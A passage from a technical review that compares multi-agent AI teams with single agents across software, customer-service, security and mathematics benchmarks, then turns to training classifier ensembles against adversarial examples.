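$$b(1-s) - a s = b - (a+b)\,s$$

which is positive only when $s$ is below $b/(a+b)$. A better single agent leaves the team fewer failures to repair and more successes to spoil. But the break-even point depends entirely on $a$ and $b$. A team that repairs 40% of failures and spoils 20% of successes breaks even at 67%, while one that repairs 10% and spoils 40% breaks even at 20%. It would be surprising if 45% were right for merger research and Minecraft alike.

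### How well the rule predicted

Kim and colleagues checked the rule on 16 combinations of model and task set, eight on SWE-bench Verified and eight on Terminal-Bench. In 15 of them, it correctly predicted whether the best team would beat the single agent. The exception was GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, where the single agent solved 65% and the best team 70%.

Each of these scores comes from only 20 tasks, so one task is worth five points and the margin of error is about 20 points either way. In six of the 16 combinations, including the exception, the single agent and the best team were exactly one task apart. Taking the best of four teams also gives the teams four chances to score high by luck. If the single agent is compared with the average of the four teams instead, the rule is right for 13 of the 16 combinations. In the other three, it predicted a gain but the teams did worse.

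The full regression also predicts which of the five structures will work best. It was right for 87% of the combinations left out of the fitting, compared with 20% for random choice and 54% for a prediction from the model's ability alone. However, it had already been fitted to other results on the same six task sets. For three newer models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash) doing web research, it predicted that a hybrid team would be best, but a hybrid team was best for none of them.

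Predicting the actual success rates is harder still. The cross-validated $R^2$, the share of variation the regression explains in results it was not fitted to, is 0.373. Kim and colleagues reported 0.513 in January 2026, when the study had only 180 combinations and four task sets. A much simpler regression on the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so most of the 0.373 has little to do with coordination.

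The most serious statistical problem is that the 260 results are not independent. At least 40 come from each set of tasks, and anything peculiar about Minecraft affects all the Minecraft results. A cluster-robust correction allows for this by treating the data as six groups. After the correction, the p-value for the interaction between the single agent's success rate and the number of agents (the −0.236 in the formula) rises from 0.004 to 0.105, so the interaction is no longer statistically significant.

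Kim and colleagues still call saturation their most robust finding, because the effect of the single agent's success rate on its own holds after the correction. But that effect is positive (0.250), meaning that systems of all kinds do better on tasks where single agents do well. This would also be true if teams helped equally everywhere. The claim that teams stop helping depends on the interaction. The journal version describes the threshold as "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle", which is about as strong a claim as the evidence can support.

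### Two measures of error amplification

In their January article, Kim and colleagues wrote that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. They described this as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. Single agents already failed on 53.4% of tasks, so the 17.2 figure can't mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers.

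The full paper has a separate measure for wrong answers, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's:

$$A_{\text{task}} = \frac{1-P_{\text{team}}}{1-P_{\text{single}}}$$

Kim and colleagues put the ratio of a team's failure rate to a single agent's at about 1.1 to 1.3. Independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks overall and single agents on 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. For centralised teams the ratio was 1.01, so they failed about as often as single agents.

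The larger figures are estimates, based on the tokens in the agents' records, or traces, of how much extra work results from coordination failures: 4.4 times for centralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid, 7.8 for decentralised and 17.2 for independent ones. The last figure is hard to interpret because independent agents never coordinate, so Kim and colleagues found no coordination failures in those teams when they sorted errors by type.

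Their counts of factual errors are better evidence that checking helps. Teams in which an orchestrator or the other agents checked the work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents, while independent teams made 4.6% more. The reduction is worthwhile, but far smaller than the difference between 17.2 and 4.4 suggests.

The trace measure provides some indirect support for the 45% rule, though it doesn't show a turning point at 45% or any other success rate. Its interaction with the single agent's success rate is negative and remains significant after the cluster-robust correction (p = 0.030). Kim and colleagues assigned one value of the measure to each structure, with single agents lowest at 1.0, so the negative interaction means that teams, especially independent ones, tend to fall further behind on tasks where single agents do well.

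### The trouble with comparing a gain to its own baseline

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule on customer service. They first had to address a statistical artifact that can make such a rule appear in data that contain no real relationship.

Suppose three models all have a true success rate of 50%, both alone and in a team, so the team never makes any difference. On a short test, luck moves the single agents' scores:

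| Model | Single agent | Team | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 50% | +10 |
| B | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| C | 60% | 50% | −10 |

Teams now seem to help below 50% and hurt above it, and a line through the three points has a slope of −1. Model A was unlucky when it worked alone, and its team didn't have the same bad luck. The slope is negative by construction because the single agent's score is both the baseline and the number subtracted to calculate the gain. Luck in the team's scores would add scatter but wouldn't remove the slope on average.

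Real differences between models dilute this effect. If the models' true success rates have variance $\sigma_p^2$, luck adds variance $\sigma_e^2$ to the single agents' scores, and the true gain has nothing to do with ability, Yang and Shi prove that the slope approaches

$$-\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_p^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

With 20 tasks and a success rate of 50%, the measured rate varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 11 points. If the true rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, the slope is about −0.24, so the team's gain appears to shrink by 2.4 points for every ten-point rise in the single model's success rate.

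The validation on 16 combinations is vulnerable to this problem because it uses the same score from 20 tasks both to place a model above or below 45% and to calculate the team's gain. Yang and Shi simulated validations of that size. The rule predicted the sign of the gain correctly 60% of the time on average even when the true gain didn't depend on ability, and 74% of the time when the gain fell steadily with ability. Even with a real effect, it reached 15 out of 16 in only 4% of simulations, so Kim and colleagues' result probably involved some luck.

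Their regression seems to have a similar weakness, although it predicts success rates rather than gains. It includes the single agents themselves, whose baseline and result are the same number. A team's result can't match a noisy baseline that closely, and this alone pushes the interaction below zero.

### Customer service with simulated customers

In Yang and Shi's test, a model plays a customer of an airline, a shop or a phone company, and the agent must solve the customer's problem while following the company's written policy. The phone company's customers can also change things on their own devices. Success depends mainly on whether the database or the device is in the right state when the conversation ends.

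The team consisted of three copies of one model: an orchestrator that planned and talked to the customer, a database agent that looked up and changed records, and a policy advisor that answered questions about the rules. Yang and Shi publicly registered their plan, then compared the team with a single agent for six models in about 7,950 simulated conversations. Each team could generate up to four times as many tokens as the single agent used in a fairly long conversation (the 75th percentile). To avoid the problem described above, in the main analysis they measured a model's ability at one company by its single-agent scores at the other two.

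The team did worse in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed the basic technical checks, and about the same in the other. In the main analysis of 12 combinations, the weighted average change was −28 points (confidence interval −44 to −12).

The single agent scored clearly below 45% in two combinations, both at the phone company, so the rule predicted that a team would do better. Instead, GPT-5 nano fell from 32.7% alone to 19.3% in a team, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite fell from 34.0% to 12.0%. With the token limit removed, the Flash-Lite team matched the single agent but used 5.5 times the tokens, while the GPT-5 nano team was still ten points behind. The rule was right about all ten combinations clearly above 45%, but always choosing the single agent would have been right for all 12.

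Yang and Shi could not determine whether the team's disadvantage grows with the model's ability, which is the other half of the rule. The estimated slope was −0.41, but its confidence interval ran from −1.51 to +0.68 because the same model's results varied so much from company to company. Flash-Lite, for example, scored 34% at the phone company and about 78% at the other two.

Most of the losses came from the 666 of 1,950 team conversations in which the team ran out of tokens. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 91.3% of the time on its own at the phone company but only 10.7% of the time in a team, where 68% of its conversations ran out of tokens. The team was also supposed to prevent wrongful changes to the records, but conversations that failed because of such a change only fell from 55 to 43, too small a difference to rule out chance. Failures to make a necessary change rose from 126 to 268.

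Yang and Shi acknowledge that a flaw in the team's design may explain much of this. The orchestrator ordered every change to the database, but only the database agent had the descriptions of the tools for making those changes. About 13% of the orchestrator's orders named a tool that didn't exist. The database agent carried out 25% of the orders exactly as written, while the registered plan required 90%. In a trial with 18 orders, showing the orchestrator the descriptions raised that share to 72%. The plan called for repeating the whole test after such a fix, but Yang and Shi did not repeat it.

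As a control, they also tested a single agent on three of the combinations. It planned and reviewed each action as the team did, under the same token limit. With Flash-Lite at the phone company, this agent scored 36.0% and the team scored 12.0%, so the extra planning steps were not what hurt the team. But the single agent could see the tool descriptions, so the gap could come from dividing the work, hiding the tools, or both.

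A team clearly beat a single model only when Yang and Shi changed the model that played the customer. With GPT-4.1 as an airline customer, GPT-5 nano scored 37.3% alone and ten points higher in a team, which fits the rule. But this was one of many comparisons, and when the original model played the customer, the team and the single model had scored about the same.

These results count more against the team that Yang and Shi built than against the rule. In their validation, Kim and colleagues tested whether the best of four structures could beat the single agent, while Yang and Shi tried only one, with a handicap. Customer service is also hard to divide, since customers reveal what they want gradually and only one agent can talk to them. Still, a low score shows only that there are failures to fix, not that a particular team can fix them, and a developer who built this team because the single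 agent scored 33% would have made the service worse.

### Gains above the threshold

The rule can also fail in the other direction. In *Do More Agents Help?*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a common test framework called BenchAgent to compare six team designs with a single agent. All ran on GPT-4.1 and answered 3,302 questions from ten benchmarks three times. The single agent scored above 45% on every benchmark, from 48.9% on competition mathematics to 94.2% on school mathematics, so the rule predicts that no team would help.

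In 39 of the 60 comparisons between a team and the single agent, the team did score lower. But on seven of the ten benchmarks, at least one team design scored higher. A debate-style design called ChatEval raised the score for following detailed instructions from 63.1% to 85.3%. EvoAgent, which revises its agents' prompts as it runs, raised the score on hard reasoning problems from 78.3% to 94.6%. Kim and colleagues' validation counted only the best team. By that standard, the rule was right on three of the ten benchmarks.

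This doesn't contradict the rule in the setting where Kim and colleagues developed it, since most of these questions don't require an agent to explore an environment and react to what it finds. ChatEval also used 4.3 times as many tokens as the single agent, so a single agent with the same budget might achieve part of its gain. EvoAgent, the only design that did better than the single agent overall (79.7% against 76.7%), used 1.27 times as many.

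Fu and colleagues ran the same designs on GAIA, where questions do require searching and tools, and the result there fits the prediction. The single agent scored 37.6%, and the best team, a design called Jarvis, scored 46.7% with fewer tokens. Three of the six teams beat the single agent in one run of 165 questions.

A team can do worse than a single agent that is already good, as happened in one ChatEval run on school mathematics. Fu and colleagues compared the first agent's answer with the final one on 371 problems. The final answer was wrong on 36 problems that the first agent had got right, and right on only 6 that it had got wrong. In one case, the agents' replies still contained the right answer, but the final output did not.

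### Four agents reading a codebase

*AgentRadio* (Ren, Zang and colleagues, 2026) cites the 45% rule as a reason to expect a team to help with questions about large codebases. It used 124 questions about 11 real software projects, which typically require an agent to run the software and trace what it does across many files. A single Claude Code agent with Opus 4.6 answered 32.3% correctly, and a team of four answered 62.1%.

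The team's success depended heavily on how its members communicated. When one agent divided up the question and the others worked separately, accuracy rose only to 39.5%, and on questions about a system's overall design it fell from 15 correct answers to 13, out of 44. Accuracy reached 51.6% when the agents negotiated the division and reviewed each other's findings. The rest of the gain came from letting messages arrive while an agent was still working, so that it could use another agent's findings without stopping to wait for them.

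One question required evidence about individual requests to a storage server, which the server doesn't log by default. When agents had to stop work to receive messages, one agent found the setting that turns the logs on but never told the others, and the team agreed that no such logs existed. When messages arrived during the work, an agent turned on the logs and shared them, and the answer included all 16 required statements, up from 11. Messages can't help if no agent has the right idea. On another question, every agent drew the same wrong conclusion from its tests, and the team scored five out of nine with either method.

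The full team cost $19.45 per question, compared with $2.96 for the single agent. To check whether the extra spending alone explained the gain, Ren and colleagues ran the single agent six times, for $17.76 per question, and reported the best run, which scored 37.9%. This is a weak equal-compute comparison because it discards five of the six runs. A single agent that read all six of its earlier answers and wrote a new one would have been a stronger baseline. The 24-point gap is large enough that coordination probably explains much of it, but the test doesn't establish how much.

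The direction of the result fits the rule, as does that of a repeat with the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 29.0% alone and 50.8% in a team. Neither result shows what happens above the threshold. The newer Opus 4.8 scores 57.2% on these questions alone, so the rule predicts that four copies would do no better than one, but Ren and colleagues didn't test this.

Whether the single agent scores below 45% also depends on the grading. An answer counts as correct only if it contains every required statement, about ten per question. Graded this way, the single agent with Opus 4.6 scores 32.3%, so the rule predicts that a team will help. If each statement is graded separately, the same answers score 84.2% (the team's score 93.1%), and the rule predicts no gain.

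## Teams of current models on software, security and mathematics

The strongest models of late 2026 succeed alone at many jobs that earlier models failed at, so a team has fewer failures left to fix. They can also divide up a job without a human assigning the roles. Teams may therefore be easier to set up but less useful than before.

### Fifty web applications

Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared single agents with teams on Vibe Code Bench, a test of building complete web applications from a written specification. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each built the same 50 applications, alone and as a team, at medium and maximum reasoning effort. In each team, an orchestrator could run up to five subagents at once. It received only a short instruction to split the work into independent parts, delegate them, then combine and check the results. Other agents tested each finished application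 by clicking through it in a browser, and the score is the average share of these tests that passed.

| Model and effort | Score alone | Score as a team | Cost per application, alone and as a team | Median minutes, alone and as a team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol, medium | 77.6% | 84.9% | $1.22, $3.07 | 12.4, 11.9 |
| Sol, maximum | 89.0% | 90.4% | $4.82, $8.54 | 38.4, 27.6 |
| Opus, medium | 91.5% | 91.2% | $4.08, $9.10 | 20.3, 26.6 |
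| Opus, maximum | 89.8% | 93.2% | $23.77, $122 | 74.7, 174.1 |

Depending on the model and effort, a team cost between 1.8 and 5.1 times as much as the same model alone. Only Sol's gain of 7.3 points at medium effort was statistically significant (p = 0.005), and it would stay significant after correcting for four comparisons. Each setup ran only once, but some of the luck evens out over 50 applications, and the confidence intervals allow for the rest. For Opus at maximum effort, the interval runs from 1.4 points worse to 8.3 points better, so a useful gain is still possible.

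Sol did better with a team even though the single agent scored far above 45%, the level at which Kim and colleagues expect teams to stop helping. But their threshold applies to the share of tasks an agent completes, while this score also gives credit for applications that only partly work.

A developer who wants more than 77.6% from Sol can pay for a team or for more reasoning. The team added 7.3 points for an extra $1.85 per application, or about 25 cents a point. A single agent at maximum effort added 11.4 points for an extra $3.60, or about 32 cents a point, but took three times as long as the team. Opus alone at medium effort scored higher than both, at 91.5%. It cost $4.08, about a dollar more than the team, and was cheaper and faster than Sol alone at maximum effort.

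Sol's orchestrator split the application among parallel subagents within the first few minutes and tested the result itself. Opus's orchestrator usually began by writing a shared agreement on how the parts would fit together, then sent out builders and testers in successive waves. Less of the work ran in parallel as a result, and at maximum effort the Opus team took 2.3 times as long as the single agent.

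### Paying to read the same text again

Most of the extra money went on cached input, which is the context an agent has to reread every time it acts. The provider keeps a processed copy and charges less for it than for new text, but it charges again at every call. If the context starts with $s$ tokens and each call adds $k$, then $n$ calls read a total of

$$ns + k\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

Suppose the specification takes 10,000 tokens and each call adds 1,000 to the history. A single agent that makes 100 calls reads about 6 million tokens. Five subagents that make 20 calls each must all read the specification, but their histories stay short, so together they read only about 2 million. Splitting the same work should therefore reduce the number of tokens reread, as it did on Anchan and Sen's ledgers.

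With Opus at maximum effort, by contrast, the subagents read a median of 224 million cached tokens per application and the orchestrator 17 million, compared with 55 million for the single agent. The team probably made far more calls, as successive waves of agents built, tested and repaired the application. One team was still checking its work when time ran out, at an estimated cost of $189. We can therefore infer little from the 3.4-point difference, which may be chance, about how a team would do with the single agent's budget.

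### A search for security flaws

An agent can often find a security flaw in one file without knowing what is wrong in another, whereas the parts of a web application have to fit together. In August 2026, Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instruction, to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all shared a forum. They reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. For comparison, Anthropic assigned independent agents to particular sections of the code.

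With the model Mythos Preview, the coordinating group found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, while the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The group looks three times as productive, at 9.9 vulnerabilities per million tokens compared with 3.2.

But Anthropic had told the independent agents to look in the core code, and roughly half of the group's finds were outside it. In the core code, the group found about 133, or 4.9 per million tokens. Anthropic considers this comparable to the independent agents' 3.2, which is reasonable because those agents made only 21 finds, so their true rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 5. The 4.9 is a slight underestimate, since the group spent some of its 27 million tokens outside the core code.

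A similar yield makes sense if the agents worked in much the same way in both arrangements. A copy of Mythos Preview that is reading a file for flaws gains little from messages about other files. Messages matter more for deciding which file to read next, and the group was free to search wherever flaws seemed easiest to find. Its agents also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. The experiment can't separate the benefits of coordination from those of that freedom. A third group, free to search anywhere but unable to communicate, would have helped.

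The choice of model made a large difference too, since a coordinating group running on Opus 4.8 found only 41 vulnerabilities.

The group found 266 vulnerabilities and the independent agents found 21. Twelve appeared on both lists, which is under 5% of the group's finds but 57% of the independent agents' finds. Adding the independent agents to the group would have raised the total from 266 to 275, though Anthropic calls the two methods largely complementary.

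The overlap is more useful for estimating how many flaws both methods missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. If the group found 57% of the flaws that the independent agents had found, it may have found about 57% of all the findable flaws in the core code. That suggests a total of

$$\frac{133 \times 21}{12} \approx 233$$

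Together the two methods found about 142 of the flaws, which would leave around 90. The true number is probably higher, because the calculation assumes that the two searches were independent and that every flaw was equally easy to find. Both searches used Mythos Preview, which is likely to find the same easy flaws twice and miss the same difficult ones. A different model might therefore find more than another run with Mythos Preview.

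### Up to eighty agents building one game

Anthropic also asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to create a text-based fantasy game playable in a browser. Each group had 12 hours, a forum and a shared code repository. To change the game, an agent opened a pull request, a proposed change that takes effect once somebody merges it into the main version. If two agents have changed the same lines, somebody has to reconcile the changes before merging.

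Larger groups merged a smaller share of their pull requests. The number of pairs of agents whose work might conflict rises from 45 in a group of ten to 3,160 in a group of 80. The merged share fell most steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the oldest models in the experiment. In groups of 80, Sonnet agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus agents opened 980, but both closed few of them and often abandoned changes that conflicted.

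Anthropic also measured how much agents worked on the same files. For each file an agent contributed to, code sharing is the proportion that other agents wrote, and files count for more if the agent wrote more of them. For example, an agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another has a score of

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9}{0.9 + 0.1} = 0.18$$

Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests, but they avoided conflicts mainly because the typical agent kept almost entirely to its own files. Only Sonnet 5, the most recent of the five models, merged a high share of its changes while also working on other agents' code.

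It makes sense for agents to avoid each other when the parts of a task are independent, as in the search for vulnerabilities. But a game's rules, map and interface have to work together, and merging a change doesn't in itself improve the game. All the groups produced bad games, which didn't run at a speed people could follow and had baffling interfaces. Anthropic tried assigning teams such as programmers, artists and play testers, and separately tried putting one agent in charge as chief executive, but neither made much difference. It concludes that models have poor taste in games and need a lot of human direction. If so, adding agents is unlikely to help, because 80 copies of a model are likely to have the same taste, just as they tend to make the same choices elsewhere.

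Anthropic compared groups with other groups, so the experiment doesn't show whether a single agent would have made a better game in the same 12 hours.

### Hard problems in mathematics

Mathematical proofs provide better evidence that teams help. In December 2026, Lattimer and colleagues reported results for GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 of the hardest problems in ArXivMath, a collection of research-level mathematics. Independent agents solved 35%, a team of four solved 57%, and a "phased organisation" solved 78%.

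Agents that work together tend to settle too early on one line of reasoning, which Lattimer and colleagues call an idea basin, and stay there. To counter this, their phased system first explores alternatives, then has a team check each promising answer.

The percentages correspond to 8, 13 and 18 solved problems, so each change of organisation added five. Even if the better system solved every problem the other did, a difference of five would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The full difference of ten is much harder to attribute to chance.

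The cause of the improvement is less clear. The phased organisation combines wider exploration with checking by a team, and the three scores don't separate the effects of the two or show that the budgets were equal. A system that pursues several ideas and assigns a team to check each answer could easily use many times as many tokens as agents working separately, and some of the gain may come from the extra tokens.

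*Fork-and-Flush* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) provides separate evidence that agents do better on the same budget when they escape the ideas they are stuck on. It studied agents that repeatedly propose a solution, test it and try to improve it, on 13 research and engineering tasks lasting up to several days. Separate runs of the same agent often got stuck at very different scores, and a lot of extra computing didn't close the gaps. The paper's remedy is to periodically fork the agent into parallel copies that keep the accumulated files but start with an empty conversation. After a fixed period, the agent continues from the copy with the highest score.

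At equal compute, this method scored 66.0% higher than a single uninterrupted run and 44.4% higher than the best of several separate runs. These are relative gains on a scale that sets each task's lowest result to 0 and its highest to 1, so the differences in the original scores may be much smaller. The copies don't divide the task or send each other messages, so the result is evidence for fresh starts rather than teamwork. The method also needs a reliable score for choosing the best copy, which is available when a computer simulation can test the work but usually not for a half-finished proof.

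In October 2026, First Proof (2026) gave five AI systems ten research problems whose solutions mathematicians had not yet made public. About 30 experts graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. GPT-6 Astra, working alone, solved 7 of the 10 for a total of $36. ProofCouncil, a system that an academic team built around several models, solved 9 for $1,888. It cost 52 times as much in total, and about $926 for each additional problem solved.

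ProofCouncil also had adequate citations in seven solutions, compared with four for Astra. But its advantage may not have come entirely from combining models. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists ProofCouncil's members as GPT-6 Astra and four other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One of those four is the Pro version of Astra, which may be better at mathematics than Astra even when used alone. A fairer comparison would spend $1,888 on repeated attempts by the best member and on checking them.

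Spending more didn't make up for a weaker model, either. A system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 cost about $2,000, slightly more than ProofCouncil, and every answer it submitted contained major errors. In the previous round, which used different problems, ProofCouncil solved 7 for $3,200 and OpenAI's model solved 5 for $117. A single model can now solve as many problems as the ProofCouncil team did then, for about a ninetieth of the price.

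In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by a far larger team of agents, that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reported that month that about 10,000 agents had found the proof in 88 hours. *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work*, a commentary by noze, says the agents exchanged intermediate results and that people had decided in advance how to organize them. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

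The proof shows that a very large team can do important work, but without a comparison we can't tell whether the team was better than a single agent given the same computing. If all the agents ran throughout, they did about a century of work, which no single agent could do in one continuous loop. A more practical baseline would be 10,000 agents working separately, with a program to check their proofs. This might also have worked, since only one agent would have to succeed, and only a comparison could show how much sharing results helped.

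### Removing subagents or training them to work together

Anthropic's article *Building agents* (October 2026) advises companies to fold subagents they don't need into the main agent. Companies often give each department its own subagent and put an orchestrator on top, so the system copies the organisation chart. One company had about a dozen specialist subagents behind a single customer service, and they were slow and hard to give a consistent voice.

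The alternative is a single agent with skills, which are sets of instructions for particular jobs. The agent sees only a short description of each skill and loads the full text when it needs it, so the instructions don't fill its context window. In Anthropic's comparisons at several companies, this design often produced better results than either a team of subagents or one enormous prompt, and often at lower cost and with less delay. Anthropic would keep subagents in three cases:

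- A single agent gets measurably worse as its context fills up.
- Several tasks have to run in parallel, each in a fresh context that the software can discard afterwards.
- A single agent struggles to choose the right tool or has conflicting instructions.

Removing subagents can also cause errors. KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), a German summary of the article, describes a support agent that became faster after such a merger but answered a delivery-date question without checking with the shipping specialist. Anthropic recommends starting with about ten test tasks with known good results, merging one subagent at a time, and checking which individual tasks change. Each task should run several times, because in one example a new fault appeared in only one of two runs.

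The evidence behind this advice is weak. As KIberblick points out, the article doesn't name the customers, and it promotes Anthropic's own migration tools. But Anthropic sells tokens, so it has little immediate incentive to tell customers to use fewer. The comparisons mostly count against dividing work by department, and much less against teams that search in parallel or check finished work.

Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) agrees that hand-written structures won't last, but expects better teams to replace them. People once had to tell language models to think step by step, until training made the instruction unnecessary. Epoch AI expects the same to happen to prompts that fix the number of subagents or their roles. With enough trial and error in training, a model could learn how many subagents to create, how to divide a task among them and how to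 resolve conflicts. These decisions depend on the task, so an agent that has seen the task should make them better than a programmer guessing in advance.

Developments since August 2025 partly support this forecast. OpenAI and Anthropic now both let a model create and direct its own subagents. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) admits he wrongly expected that people would need to design groups of agents as carefully as they design companies. Sonnet 5's results in the game experiment also suggest that working together is partly a separate skill, as does the finding that Mythos Preview was much better than Opus 4.8 at finding vulnerabilities but no better at sharing code. Training could plausibly improve that skill. But people designed both ProofCouncil and the phased organisation used on ArXivMath, and both did better than simpler arrangements, so human design still seems useful on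 very hard problems.

Epoch AI's argument supports trained teams over prompted ones better than it supports teams over single agents. Epoch AI acknowledges that teams cost more and offer large gains only on tasks that divide into parts without much shared context. It believes most economically important tasks are like this but calls the question open. Vals AI's results are a reason for caution, because its orchestrators could organise their own teams with very little instruction, and only one of the four teams was clearly better than the single agent. Training also keeps improving the single agent that a team has to beat. Opus 5.5 already scores 91.5% alone, so even a perfect team could gain only 8.5 percentage points.

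## Training an ensemble so that one adversarial example does not fool every member

A single altered picture can often fool most of an ensemble, because networks trained separately on the same data tend to have the same weak points. Since 2017 researchers have tried several ways to train members whose weak points differ. These methods have helped mostly against attackers who can't see the ensemble's weights.

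### Why an example made for one network fools another

*DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) starts from a conjecture by Ilyas and others about what image classifiers learn. Some features of a picture, such as the shape of a dog's ears, survive small changes to the pixels. Others are faint patterns that predict the label well across the dataset but mean nothing to a person, and a small change can erase or reverse them. Training rewards anything that predicts the label, so a network learns both kinds.

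The faint patterns, called non-robust features, are in the dataset, so two networks trained on it will learn many of the same ones even if they start from different random weights. If an attacker adds a faint "cat" pattern to a picture of a dog, both networks are likely to label the picture "cat".

How often an example transfers also depends on how the attacker made it. Wang and colleagues altered 1,000 pictures to fool ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and then showed them to networks of other designs. These are the percentages of pictures that each network got wrong:

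| Attack on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | Swin | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated gradient steps | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 15.7 | 7.5 |
| The same with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 28.1 | 14.5 |
| GRA, a stronger transfer attack | 97.5 | 84.6 | 81.9 | 70.9 | 46.3 |

With momentum, each step follows a running average of past gradients, which smooths out quirks of ResNet-50. All three attacks almost always fool ResNet-50, but their success on ViT ranges from 7.5% to 46.3%. A low transfer rate may therefore mean only that the attack was poor. Different designs seem to help, since the vision transformers Swin and ViT resisted all three attacks better than the convolutional networks did.

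Training the same design several times helps much less. In *LOTOS*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2024) attacked ResNet-18 networks with adversarial examples made on other networks, using pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One network classified 16.1% of the altered pictures correctly, three averaged networks 16.4%, and nine 17.0%. The benefit isn't always this small, since *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Model-Level Mixture-of-Experts Architectures for Semantic Segmentation* (2024) cites an earlier comparison in which such ensembles beat single classifiers.

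An attacker who can see the weights does even better. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) independently trained three small networks that together classified 93.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Projected gradient descent with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.02, or about 5/255, reduced this accuracy to 6.6%, below the 10% expected from random guessing.

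### What averaging can gain

A simple model shows why even quite different members add little robustness. Suppose each member is a linear classifier with score $f_i(x) = w_i \cdot x + b_i$, which is positive when the member classifies the picture $x$ correctly, and every $w_i$ has length one. The score is then the distance from the picture to the member's boundary. Suppose this distance, called the margin, is $m$ for every member. An attacker can fool one member with a change of size $m$ in the direction $-w_i$.

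The ensemble averages the scores, so its score is also $m$. Its gradient is the average of the $w_i$, written $\bar{w}$, which is shorter than one unless all the members agree on the direction. The smallest successful attack therefore has size $m/\|\bar{w}\|$. For two members whose gradients are at an angle $\theta$, and for $k$ members whose gradients are all at right angles, this gives

$$\frac{m}{\cos(\theta/2)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad m\sqrt{k}$$

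If two members' gradients are 60 degrees apart, adding the second member makes the attack only 15% larger. At 90 degrees, it makes the attack 41% larger, and three members at right angles make it 1.73 times as large. If every pair of gradients among $k$ members has cosine $\rho$, the attack grows by a factor of $\sqrt{k/(1+(k-1)\rho)}$, the square root of the earlier formula for effective votes. With nine members and $\rho = 0.4$, the attack is 1.46 times as large.

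Whether a factor of 1.73 matters depends on the original margin. If one network's margin is a tenth of the perturbation budget, three members with orthogonal gradients raise it to about a sixth, and an attacker can still fool the ensemble easily. It would take a hundred such members to reach the budget. Gradients more than 90 degrees apart increase the margin further, but the angle can't be widened very far. For example, two linear classifiers with opposite gradients average to a constant, so their ensemble gives the same answer for every picture.

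Low transfer between members also protects an ensemble less than it seems to. If two members are orthogonal, an attack on the first doesn't change the second's score, so nothing transfers. But an attacker who can see both members can fool them both with a change only 41% larger than the one needed to fool a single member. A majority vote among three orthogonal members has the same weakness, since the attacker has to fool only two of them.

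This analysis assumes straight-line distance, but most of the tests below use the $\ell_\infty$ norm, under which orthogonal gradients may not help. Suppose three classifiers each use a different third of the picture. Their gradients are orthogonal, but the attacker may change every pixel by the full budget, so attacking all three requires no larger budget than attacking one. Real networks are nonlinear, so the linear model describes them only near the original picture, but it is still a useful guide to what a diversity method would have to achieve.

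### Borrowing other models' adversarial examples

The main alternative to making members different is to make each one harder to fool. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the network at every training step and trains it on the altered pictures:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon} L(x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights. The brackets contain the attacker's search, and training lowers the loss that results from it. This pushes the network towards robust features. It also takes a lot of extra computation, often needs a larger network, and lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures.

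Florian Tramèr and co-authors introduced a variant of adversarial training in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017). *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes the steps. To train a classifier $F$, the developer first trains three others, $F_1$, $F_2$ and $F_3$. For each picture, the developer takes one gradient step against each of the three separately, then trains $F$ on the three altered pictures. Because adversarial examples transfer between models, many of these pictures would fool $F$ too.

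Despite its name, this method produces one model, and the other three only supply training examples. Their weights stay fixed, so $F$ can't learn to weaken those examples instead of resisting them, as can happen when a network trains on single-step attacks against itself. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the method converges more slowly than ordinary adversarial training, and an attack that takes a random step before the gradient step can still fool the trained model. Some later papers use the same name for training an actual ensemble on adversarial examples.

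### Different second choices and different gradients

Pang and colleagues wanted members to disagree only about wrong answers. Their method, adaptive diversity promoting or ADP, trains all members together and subtracts this quantity from the usual loss:

$$\alpha\, \mathcal{H}(\mathcal{F}) + \beta \log \det(\tilde{M}^\top \tilde{M})$$

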